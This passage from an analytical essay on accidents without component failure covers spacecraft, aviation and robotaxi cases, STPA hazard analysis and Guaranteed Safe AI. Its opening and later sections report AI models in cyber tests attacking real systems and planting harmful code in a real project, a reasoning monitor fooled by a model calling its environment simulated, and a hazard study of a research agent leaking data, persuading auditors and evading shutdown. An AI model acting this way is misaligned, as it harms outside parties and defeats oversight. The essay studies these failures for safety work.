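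Anthropic paused its outside cyber tests and built a monitor that blocks a model's action and ends the task if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed and to confirm that the exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it. It also asks them to watch the runs as they happen.

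### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The models had received false information and seemed to have attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of a simulation. By 9 September, after closer study, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements about them.

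The researchers mostly relied on rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changing what it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding hours of work, and these copies were much more likely to recognize that the evidence came from a real system.

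Anthropic called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Its researchers then built an imitation of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true.

The reruns also weaken the most reassuring result from July, that the internal research model stopped by itself. In most reruns, it continued the attack. Google's argument that its model stopped is therefore incomplete. Google's model stopped all three times, which is better evidence than a single stop, but reruns would be needed to show how reliably it stops.

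One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because of how it interacted with the model. The monitor checked the model's reasoning for reckless behavior, but in that reasoning the model kept referring to its environment as simulated, so the monitor rated its actions as posing no risk to anyone. Anthropic's ordinary cyber safeguards would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, but the test required them to be off.

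The misconfiguration at Irregular made its incidents possible, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In a different test in July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model was asked to retrieve information from a simulated network. After failing, it tried unsuccessfully to plant harmful code in a real software project. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the institute found that the model continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Anthropic's reruns from one point in the record produced the attack 83 percent of the time with Mythos 5, and between 0 and 13 percent of the time with three other models.

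### What a language model's specification would be

The environment at Irregular was a component, and it probably failed. If the two companies had agreed in writing that it would be sealed, it broke its specification. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" could also mean that each company had a different idea of what Irregular was supposed to provide. But Irregular says the access was unintentional, so even then the environment did not do what its builders wanted.

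Judging the models is harder, because it isn't clear what their specification was. The prompt is one candidate, but it gave no location for the flag. Developers also publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, but these are in ordinary language and leave much to judgment. The invented rules below could plausibly appear in such a description, and the verdict on the same events depends on which rule applies.

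| Rule | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to retrieve the flag | Followed | Followed | Broken when it stopped |
| Do not attack real systems | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Do not attack systems you take to be real | Broken | Unclear | Followed |
| Do not attack before checking properly that it is harmless | Broken | Broken | Arguable |

Under the first rule, only the model that behaved best is at fault. All of them are under the second, including one that had good reason to think it was in a simulation. Google's explanation for Gemini relies on something like the third rule, under which a model is not at fault if it stops once it recognizes that a system is real. But applying that rule to Mythos 5 requires knowing what the model believed was real, and Anthropic found its statements about this unreliable. Anthropic's criticism of Mythos 5 fits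 the fourth rule better. In July, the company had already said that the model went too far "regardless of what it believed about its environment".

A specification would also have to state how often a model may break a rule, because the same model can act differently each time it runs. The six intrusions in Anthropic's first review amount to one in about 23,500 runs, but Mythos 5 did something similar in most runs of the imitation exercise. The intrusions were probably rare because models seldom had an open connection while being unable to reach their intended target. Anthropic admitted that it had never tested an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real, and it has now added one.

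Anthropic's new instructions for outside testers would settle part of the question in advance. Each prompt should state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and phrase the boundaries as orders. "You do not have internet access" is a claim about the world, which makes it a domain assumption (D) in the formula S, D ⊢ R. If it is false, a model that uses the connection has not disobeyed anything. "You should not access the internet" is part of the specification (S), so a model that goes online after reading it has failed, even if the environment was not sealed.

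## What the cases share, and whether it is true that no component failed

Whether Mythos 5 failed in its security test depends on which rule it is judged by. The same is true of Mars Polar Lander, whose touchdown software met one project document and arguably broke another. The table compares the cases on this point and several others. Its last row, Mars Climate Orbiter, is there for contrast, because in that case a program plainly broke its written specification. The table leaves out the faults in CompCert, IronFleet's build tool and Lean, which were defects in single parts.

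| Case | Part people had checked or trusted | False or missing assumption | Who had the missing knowledge | Did a component fail? | How firm is the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch reactor | Control program | The need for cooling does not rise after an alarm | Nobody had all of it; the hazard study team did not understand the program | The oil signal was false, but a true one would have done the same harm | Clear, but from one short account |
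| Mars Polar Lander | Touchdown software | A leg sensor reads touchdown twice in a row only on the ground | Engineers who had tested the legs | Not by the software requirements; arguably by the system requirements | Probable, with no data from the descent |
| Warsaw | Braking logic | Both shock absorbers carry 6,300 kg whenever the aircraft is on the runway | Not established, though the crew's instruments showed the tailwind | Yes, the crew exceeded the tailwind limit | Firm |
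| Überlingen | TCAS | Both crews follow their advisories | The Tupolev's crew, who received both instructions | Yes, the controller; the crew's case is disputed | Firm |
| ACAS Xu prototype | Networks with proved properties | Good advice in a few regions keeps aircraft apart over time | Nobody knew of the encounters until Bak and Tran searched | One network disagreed with its table; otherwise unsettled | Reproduced in simulation, no real loss |
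| Chapar | Verified algorithm | The network never duplicates a message | The developers, who wrote it into their model | Yes, the connecting code | Reproduced in tests |
| Verdi | Verified list-building function | Memory does not run out | Apparently nobody | No | Reproduced in tests |
| Tempe | Driving software with a safety driver | The driver notices what the software mishandles | Uber, which had caught drivers using phones | Yes, the driver | Firm |
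| San Francisco | Each robotaxi's program | A remote assistant answers quickly | Waymo, which knew its fleet and its staffing | Apparently no car did; perhaps the hotline | Likely, mostly on Waymo's word |
| Paired language models | Claude 3 Opus, tested alone | No other model supplies the harmful part | Only the user saw both halves | Not Opus; the weaker model is arguable | Shown by experiment, as deliberate misuse |
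| Irregular's security tests | The sealed test environment | The models cannot reach the internet | Neither company, by their own account | Probably the environment; the models under some rules | The open connection is certain, the models' reasons less so |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Trajectory model | The thruster data are in metric units | Navigators had seen that the figures did not agree | Yes, the program that wrote the data | Firm |

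### How the cases sort

In most of these cases, the domain assumption, D in the formula S, D ⊢ R, was false. The reactor program, the Airbus braking logic, Uber's driving software and Chapar's algorithm each depended on a condition in the world that did not hold at the time. So did the security tests at Irregular, which depended on the models being unable to get out.

Mars Polar Lander also had a false assumption, but its particular problem was a weakened specification, because the software requirements left out the rule against using early sensor data. The ACAS Xu properties were too weak from the start to guarantee safe flight.

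At Überlingen, TCAS and the air traffic controller in Zurich gave conflicting instructions. In Tempe, Uber avoided a similar conflict between its self-driving system and the Volvo's own automatic braking by switching the Volvo's braking off.

In both San Francisco and Verdi, the trouble was a shared resource: the remote assistants' time in San Francisco and memory in Verdi.

The paired language models fit none of these groups well. The harm came from combining one model's skill with another's willingness to comply, so the closest fit is an unwritten assumption about which other models people would have.

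In about half of the cases, somebody already knew the fact that was needed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that this is the normal pattern. They accept that accidents can happen without a component failing, but call it a misconception that disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were freak results of unforeseeable interactions. In their account, people inside the organizations knew the hazards well, and social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting.

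Uber fits this description, because it trained its drivers to watch for jaywalkers but ran software that did not account for them. Mars Polar Lander fits it less well, because the people who tested its legs knew about the false signals but apparently did not know they were dangerous. Verdi's memory limit and the ACAS Xu encounters do not fit at all. Kroll and colleagues also took their examples from famous disasters, where a long inquiry usually finds someone who had worried beforehand.

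### Mars Climate Orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter was meant to study the weather on Mars and relay data from Mars Polar Lander. On 23 September 1999 it fired its main engine to enter orbit, passed behind the planet and was never heard from again.

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a ground program called SM_FORCES. The spacecraft occasionally had to fire small thrusters to remove momentum that had built up in its flywheels, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. SM_FORCES calculated the push and wrote it to a file that navigators used to work out the trajectory. The file's interface document required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the trajectory model underestimated each push by that factor.

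The navigators had aimed to pass 226 kilometers above Mars. In the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometers, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The spacecraft could have survived at 80. After the loss, engineers repeated the calculation with the correct units and got 57 kilometers.

By the definition used here, the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter was a component failure. The program's written specification named the units, but the program used different ones. An ordinary check of the file against its interface document would have found the error. The board advised the Mars Polar Lander team to audit all data passing between JPL and Lockheed Martin for compliance with specifications. That was good advice after the first loss, but the touchdown software would have passed an audit against its own requirements.

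Other things besides the faulty program contributed to the orbiter's loss. The spacecraft had its solar panel on one side, so pressure from sunlight turned it more than the navigation team expected, and the thrusters had to fire 10 to 14 times as often as expected. If the error grew in proportion to the number of firings, a tenth as many would have lowered the path by about 17 kilometers instead of 170, and the orbiter would probably have survived. The board listed eight contributing causes, including a navigation team that was too small and unfamiliar with the spacecraft. People also had warnings. Leveson notes that other errors made the file unusable for four months, and that within about a week of the repair its contents showed signs of underestimating the thrusters' pushes.

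### Leveson's claim and what it covers

Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, cites Mars Polar Lander as a loss in which "all the components operated as specified". She treats such accidents as a distinct kind that sturdier parts and back-ups cannot prevent.

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, is her best example. Its guidance computer ran software from the older Ariane 4, including a function that the new rocket did not need after take-off. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, that function received a value it could not handle. The designers had assumed that such an error would come from a random hardware fault, so they had made the computer shut down and hand over to its back-up. The back-up ran the same program on the same value and shut down too. The rocket veered off course and exploded.

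Writing the program twice would only partly solve the problem. Lorraine Prokop of NASA cites an experiment in which programmers wrote several versions of a program from one specification. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Leveson goes too far, however, when she writes that the components met their specifications in most of the five spacecraft accidents she compared. Ariane 5 fits, and Mars Polar Lander fits if the software document is the standard, but Mars Climate Orbiter does not. In the fourth accident, a military satellite ended up in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in the rocket's software file, which looks like a clear failure of that file. The fifth, the temporary loss of the solar observatory SOHO, followed a series of errors in changing the ground software and operating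 the spacecraft. Her description is therefore well supported for two of the five.

Among the cases in the table, "no component failed" is literally true of Verdi, and probably of the cars in San Francisco if the hotline is left out. In several others, a person, a sensor signal or a piece of connecting code did fail. But in nearly all the cases, the part people had checked did what the check required. That claim is weaker than Leveson's, though it is the one that matters for verification.

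### The case for calling it a failure

Computer scientists who study dependability define failure differently, and by their definition most of these accidents do contain one. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) says a system fails when the service it delivers departs from its function, meaning what people intend it to do. A system can fail because it broke its specification or because the specification did not describe the function properly. The paper calls the second cause a specification fault, and its examples include unwarranted assumptions, omissions and typing mistakes.

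The taxonomy separates a fault from an error and an error from a failure. A fault is the cause, and it may lie dormant for years. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. The failure is what reaches the user. Mars Polar Lander divides neatly along these lines:

- Fault: the software did not reset a variable, probably because a sentence was missing from its requirements.
- Error: IndicatorState stayed TRUE after the leg had stopped moving.
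- Failure: the engines shut off 40 meters above the ground.

The scheme also includes timing failures. The lander's software registered touchdown too early and the Airbus at Warsaw registered it too late, so both would count, even though the programs followed their rules.

This account fits common sense. Somebody made a mistake on Mars Polar Lander, and "no component failed" can suggest that nobody did. JPL's board wrote of "software errors". According to Leveson's summary, Ariane 5's investigators blamed specification and design errors in the software. An engineer who fixed the lander by adding one line of code would reasonably say that the program had been wrong.

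But the taxonomy has a drawback, which the paper itself acknowledges. If failure means departing from the intended function, people may recognize one only after they see its consequences, and failures become "subjective and disputable". For example, the Airbus interlock's nine-second delay could be a failure or something the designers accepted in exchange for protection in the air. The answer depends on how much delay they were willing to tolerate, which the accident report does not specify.

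A verifier also cannot check a function that nobody has written down. Engineers could have compared the SM_FORCES file with its specification on any day of the flight, but the requirements for the touchdown software lacked the sentence they would have needed for a similar check, and no proof tool would have supplied it.

The same point applies to learned systems. Kroll and colleagues describe an American health care model whose developers used patients' past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. The model may well have predicted costs accurately. It did not fail when measured against its training target, but it did fail under the dependability taxonomy, because its function was to find the patients who needed care.

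### What better parts can prevent

Much of the disagreement goes away if one asks what repair would have prevented the loss. Suppose that every part had met its existing specification. Mars Climate Orbiter would probably have reached its orbit. In Tempe, the safety driver would have been watching the road and probably have stopped the car in time. At Warsaw, the crew would have kept to the tailwind limit and abandoned the landing.

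The same treatment would have left the batch reactor vulnerable to the next genuine alarm that came at a bad moment. If the software document is the standard, it would not have saved Mars Polar Lander either. It also would not have prevented Verdi's crash or San Francisco's queue. Preventing these accidents requires changing a specification or the way the parts are put together.

So Leveson is right that more reliable parts cannot prevent such accidents, as long as "reliable" means conforming to an existing specification. She would be wrong if she also meant parts with better specifications, because a better-specified touchdown program would have solved the lander's problem. Avižienis and colleagues are right that a wrong specification is a fault that someone could in principle have found. The two sides mostly agree about what happened but use "failure" to mean different things.

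The taxonomy and Leveson come closest to a real difference when no single part's specification is at fault. In San Francisco, it was reasonable for a car to ask for help, and a single car's program can't set the number of assistants. The taxonomy would put the fault in the design of the whole service. That is very nearly what Leveson means by a component interaction accident, so the category still exists under the stricter vocabulary, though it includes fewer accidents.

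The number of accidents in which no component failed also depends on what engineers count as a component. Kroll and colleagues point out that treating a large AI model as a single component only appears to reduce interactions, because it hides the many components, inputs and human choices within the model. The same problem can then look like an interaction in a detailed description of the system and like the failure of one component in a less detailed one.

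### ISO 21448

Car makers have accepted the distinction in practice. The older international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It does not cover a hazard caused by a camera system that works perfectly and still misclassifies a person. ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary edition in 2019, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a vehicle function that works as its makers intended but is not good enough for the situation.

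The standard recognizes two shortcomings in a function. Its specification may be insufficient, for instance because it leaves out a type of road user, or its performance may be insufficient, as when a sensor's range is too short in rain. Either shortcoming does harm only when some feature of the scene, called a triggering condition, exposes it. The standard also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee.

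The standard ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers analyze the known hazardous scenarios and change the function or restrict where it may operate. They look for the unknown ones with varied tests and driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

These terms describe most of the Tempe crash. The changing labels were a performance insufficiency. The specification was insufficient because the program never assigned the goal of crossing to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Herzberg's crossing was the triggering condition, and it was a known hazard. The driver's phone use was a foreseeable misuse.

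The standard shows that an industry can ask for evidence about hazards that arise without a malfunction, even while the theory is unresolved. It does not settle the argument over terminology, because "insufficiency" is close to what Avižienis and colleagues call a specification fault. The standard is less useful for the San Francisco case, because its analysis starts from the function of a single vehicle, and the robotaxis' trouble came from having hundreds of them.

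### How common such losses are

The best-known figures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, in a booklet on industrial control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of 34 incidents as percentages, which correspond to these numbers:

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
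| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

People often cite the 44 percent as evidence that specifications matter more than broken parts, and it does point that way, but the sample is small. One more incident in any row would move that row by about three points. The regulator described 12 of the incidents in detail to teach engineers about preventable defects, so it had no reason to choose a representative set. The analysis is also old. According to HSE's *Out of control* (2003), it has not changed since the first edition in 1995.

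"Inadequate specification" also doesn't mean that nothing broke. If a sensor fails and the plant has no back-up because nobody specified one, the incident belongs in the first row even though a part failed. Choosing one primary cause also takes some judgment. *Causal Analysis*, a chapter on investigating incidents, describes an American gas accident that either a particular valve or proper digging procedures might have prevented, and raises the question of which one's absence was the true primary cause.

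In a 1993 paper, Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at JPL, examined errors in the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The paper covers 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that could have had serious effects, according to a 2017 summary with the same title, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. For each error, she asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had caused it, and what in the way the project worked had made that mistake likely.

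In about half of the errors, 52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo, the software had a function but did not perform it as the functional requirements specified. Those are component failures in the sense used here. However, they happened mainly because people had not recognized or understood the requirements, and nearly half of them involved missing requirements. Errors in how the software worked with other parts of the system came overwhelmingly from misunderstandings between teams, and seldom from misunderstandings within a team. Both findings would have been useful to the Mars Polar Lander teams six years later.

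Lutz's figures cover errors that engineers caught in late testing, before either spacecraft flew, not errors that caused accidents. Earlier tests had presumably removed many of the simple coding mistakes, which would make errors in requirements and interfaces a larger share of Lutz's figures than of all errors. Both spacecraft also came from the same laboratory.

Other collections are larger or more recent, but they address a different question. ARIA (2015), a French government database of industrial accidents, yields 325 cases involving the part of an automated system that processes information. These include accidents that the system caused or made worse, accidents at plants that lacked such a function, and mistakes by people supervising remotely. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) classifies the software errors behind well-known spaceflight incidents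 so that designers can prepare for the most likely ones. A related NASA list (2024) runs from the North American blackout of 2003 to Hakuto-R, a Japanese Moon lander lost in 2023. It includes software that "did not behave as expected", which can happen even when software meets its specification, so the list mixes accidents in which the software met its specification with accidents in which it did not.

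None of these sources reports how many losses occurred with every part working, or how many systems of the same type ran without trouble, so they cannot confirm Leveson's claim that such accidents are becoming more common. She argues that engineers have become better at preventing component failures, while software lets them build systems too complex to test fully, so interactions should cause a growing share of the remaining accidents. That is plausible, but the share could also grow solely because component failures have fallen.

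### Hopkins's objection to Perrow

In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that Perrow's older theory explains only a small category of accidents, because most disasters, including very large ones, do not involve the unforeseeable combination of small failures that Perrow described. He later argued that even Three Mile Island, where the theory began, had a more ordinary explanation in poor management, including the failure of the responsible people to act on warnings.

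Perrow's defenders can reply that he never said system accidents were frequent, and that he was concerned with technologies in which even one might be intolerable. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory less useful to someone deciding how to prevent the next hundred accidents. It also doesn't answer Hopkins's second point, since a disaster that people had been warned about was not beyond understanding.

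The objection is weaker against Leveson, whose wider category does not require several failures to coincide or the interaction to be unforeseeable. The reactor's program and its chemistry were simple enough that a few hours' discussion between the right people would probably have revealed the danger.

Of the accidents in the table, Überlingen comes closest to Perrow's description, because several small faults combined on one night. But management had long tolerated leaving a single controller on duty, so the accident could support Hopkins's account as easily as Perrow's.

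## What could find such flaws beforehand, and what a proof about an AI model would add

Before several of these losses, somebody knew the missing fact. Engineers usually look for such facts through hazard analysis, an organized search for the ways a system could do harm. Leveson developed one form of it, STPA, for accidents in which every part works. A newer proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, relies on a mathematical proof that would cover an AI system's effects in the world as well as its outputs.

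### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the analysis into four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, a failed mission or a leak of secrets. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard. The wind that carries it to a city is not, because engineers can't control the wind. Turning each hazard around gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.
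2. They draw the system as a set of control loops. A controller may be a program, a person or a whole team. It sends out commands, called control actions, and receives feedback about their effects.
3. They examine how each control action could create a hazard. The controller may fail to give the command, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time, or keep it up for too long or too short a time.
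4. They look for the reasons. A controller may act wrongly because of false feedback, a bad requirement, a broken part or a mistaken picture of the thing it controls. Something may also stop a correct command from taking effect.

Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to name components in the first step. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts with brake failure will tend to overlook the ways a vehicle can hit something while its brakes are working properly.

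### The Mars lander in four steps

These steps lead quickly to the command that probably destroyed Mars Polar Lander, although this reconstruction benefits from hindsight. The loss is mission failure, and two hazards could cause it. The lander could reach the ground too fast to survive (H1) or tip over after landing (H2). In the control loop, the touchdown software sends the engines a single command, to stop. It gets feedback from the three leg sensors and from the radar, which detects when the lander is 40 meters above the ground.

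| How the command could be unsafe | Engine stop | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software never stops the engines after touchdown | H2 |
| Given when dangerous | The software stops the engines before touchdown | H1 |
| Given at the wrong time | The software stops the engines more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown | H2 |
| Kept up too long or too briefly | Does not apply to a single command | |

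The second row describes the probable accident, and an analyst could write it without knowing anything about the legs. The fourth step is to find out why the software would give that command too early. It stops the engines when it takes the lander to be on the ground, so the possible reasons include these:

- A leg sensor is stuck on.
- An electrical disturbance imitates a touchdown signal.
- Something other than the ground moves the foot or the sensor.
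- A reading was false for a moment, and the software still relies on it later.

The third reason points toward the legs' deployment, and the fourth toward the variable that never went back to FALSE. But the analyst would still have needed facts that the method does not supply. Only the engineers who had tested the legs, or a new test, could have shown that the legs set off the sensors as they swung out. Somebody would also have had to read the code to see that it kept the old signal.

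A less curious analyst could have stopped sooner, because the program already required two readings in a row and ignored any sensor that was stuck on, so a false touchdown signal could have looked like a solved problem. JPL's review team got about that far with its fault tree. STPA's main advantage here would have been that analysts turn each scenario into a requirement. An analyst who wrote "the software must not act on any reading taken above 40 meters" would have restored the rule the project had lost, without learning anything about the legs.

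A system requirement called for the software to start checking the sensors early, but the handbook describes this as the software engineers' decision. An analyst who believed the handbook would probably look for the flaw only in the code.

Another of the handbook's examples shows how remote the missing knowledge can be. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The motion of the state's ferries triggered the device, so the cars could not drive off at the other end, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst could easily write down "the device disables a car that nobody is stealing", but would still have to think of ferries to foresee this case.

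### Comparisons with failure-based methods

The two most common older methods are fault trees, like the one JPL's review team drew for the lander, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, engineers list how each part could fail and what would follow.

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the evaluations they know of, STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They say that in some cases it was the only method to find the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not heard about. The handbook cites no individual studies and refers readers to presentations at workshops at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The results of other studies are less one-sided.

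*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared the three methods in an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes and the collision avoidance system TCAS). The students had two hours of training in each method and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

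| Method | Share of the requirements found | Share of the types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA came out ahead, but the first column shows only how much each method contributed to the combined list of requirements. The three shares add up to exactly 100 percent, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or, as seems more likely, the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. The column does not show how many real dangers each method caught, and a danger that all three missed does not appear anywhere.

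The measured times contradict the claim that STPA is faster, at least for beginners. The average of 116 minutes was so close to the two-hour limit that some groups may have run out of time. STPA still produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA and nearly 50% more than fault trees. The researchers had only nine final lists to score, one for each group and method.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues give evidence that each method can miss what the other finds. They applied both to a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes by itself. In the FMEA, they scored the risk of each failure by multiplying ratings from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A failed switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker posing as one of the car's measuring devices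 scored only 15 because the researchers thought it very unlikely. They warned that such scores can mislead.

| | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Found by both methods | 13 |
| Found only by FMEA | 8 |
| Found only by STPA | 9 |
| Total | 30 |

The researchers concluded that the methods give similar results. A different person carried out each analysis, so the differences in the results could come from the people as much as from the methods.

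The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed, using the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. FMEA found 13 of STPA's 22 hazards, or 59 percent. If the 21 hazards FMEA found were also 59 percent of all hazards, there were about 36 in total. The two analyses together found 30, so they missed about six. The true number is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard to find with one method is likely to be hard to find with the other.

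STPA has missed problems in published examples too. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 post to a system safety mailing list, describes how the computer scientist Daniel Jackson took an example from one of Leveson's books and modeled it in Alloy, a language whose tools automatically search a model for violations. He found problems that the STPA analysis had missed. Another researcher then used a third method and found more that Jackson seemed to have missed. The post's writer did not oppose STPA, and thought that the traditional methods worked badly and that much better ones existed.

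In a review for the Finnish research center VTT, also from 2014, Ossi Teikari compared STPA with three older methods for use in nuclear plants. He reported very positive experience with STPA so far, including finding faults that the older methods had missed. These studies support using STPA on systems with a lot of software, preferably alongside a second method and a second analyst, but not treating its list as complete.

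### A research agent inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a language model that works as a research assistant inside an AI company. The assistant runs experiments, reads and writes confidential code, and can use the web. The scenario came from an earlier paper on "AI control", which means safeguards that should prevent harm even if the model is trying to cause it. Mylius found that AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic way of identifying hazards.

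He modeled the people and programs around the assistant, including a weaker but trusted model that checks its work, a human auditor, and the team that maintains the safeguards. Of six possible losses he concentrated on one, the theft of the company's intellectual property, and of 18 hazards he concentrated on the assistant sending sensitive data outside. The third step gave results like these for the safeguards team's power to shut the assistant down:

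| How the command could be unsafe | Shutting down the assistant |
|---|---|
| Not given | The team does not shut it down while data is leaking |
| Given when it should not be | The team shuts it down when nothing has leaked |
| Given at the wrong time | The team delays after an attempted theft |
| Kept up too long | The assistant stays off after the team has dealt with the problem |

Mylius then looked for reasons behind four of the unsafe actions. The team might delay a shutdown because the company is racing to finish important research and the security staff lack the authority to insist. A bug might keep a command from erasing the assistant's memory, and nothing in the design confirms that the memory is gone. The human auditor might approve harmful work because the assistant has persuaded him to. In the fourth case, the assistant keeps information in places where the designers assumed it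 would do only its assigned work.

Only the memory bug is clearly a component failure. The delayed shutdown is closer to the accidents in earlier sections, because everyone involved might be doing the job the company gave them. The unconfirmed memory reset also resembles the security tests at Irregular, where the exercises relied on the environment being sealed and apparently nobody checked that it was. An STPA of those tests would have listed "start an exercise while the environment is connected to the internet" as an unsafe control action and shown that no feedback would reveal the connection.

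Mylius's evidence gives only limited support to his conclusion that STPA can find causes that an unstructured search may miss. He compared his results with a safety argument that was not meant to be exhaustive, and nobody searched the same system with another method. He took his list of hazards from an assumed threat model, so the analysis depended on which threats had already been imagined. He also worked from a published description rather than a real company's system. He acknowledges most of these limits, says that other systematic methods might work equally well, and calls for a trial with information from developers.

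Such a trial need not be expensive. Mylius reports that two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and Google says that fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius proposes that an AI company assign one or two people to a single threat, compare what they find with the results of its current process, and record the cost.

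### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build proof into the argument for an AI system's safety. The 17 researchers include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists in AI, and Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, because testers may simply fail to find the dangerous input. Their alternative has three parts:

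- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The names need care, because the "safety specification" here is about effects in the world. It corresponds to R, the system requirement, in the formula S, D ⊢ R. The world model plays the part of D, the domain assumptions. Write N for the AI system. An ordinary proof about a model and the proposed proof then compare like this:

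- Proof about the model alone: **N ⊢ S**
- Guaranteed Safe AI: **N, D ⊢ R**

Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish properties that relate a system's inputs to its outputs from properties that relate its inputs to outcomes in the world. The ACAS Xu properties that Reluplex checked were of the first kind. The backward search from near collisions dealt with the second kind, using the rule for how aircraft move as a very small world model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose doing the same for much more complicated systems.

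Writing R for an AI assistant is also harder than writing it for an aircraft. To require that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that it never gives advice it believes to be harmful. The verifier would then need a reliable way to find out what the model believes, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows how hard that is. Dalrymple and colleagues list approaches ranging from no specification at all to one that encodes everything people want in every context. Handwritten rules for limited properties, which engineers already use to keep robots from colliding, fall in between.

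### Whether the world model would have contained the leg signal

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column shows what each kind would have done for Mars Polar Lander, as inferred from the lander's history.

| Level | World model | Would it have included the leg signal? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | There would be nothing to inspect |
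| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can look inside | Only if its data included leg deployments |
| 2 | Learned models of causes, tested against models that people have made | Perhaps, but the test would not reveal a gap that the human models shared |
| 3 | Models of causes that human experts have fully checked | Yes, if the experts included someone who had tested the legs |
| 4 | Models proved to be faithful to the laws of physics | In principle, if they described the legs and magnets in enough detail |
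| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | Yes, but no program that ever stops the engines could pass |

The software engineers would most likely have written the lander's world model, and they did not know about the signals. Their model would probably have contained this assumption:

- **D₁**: a working leg sensor gives two touchdown readings in a row only when its foot is on the ground.

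The verifier could then have correctly proved that the original program stops the engines only on the ground, and the engines would still have stopped at 40 meters.

A more cautious model does better. Suppose that the engineers assumed only what the design needed:

- **D₂**: the same as D₁, but only for pairs of readings whose second reading comes after the 40-meter point. Before that, the sensors may read anything.

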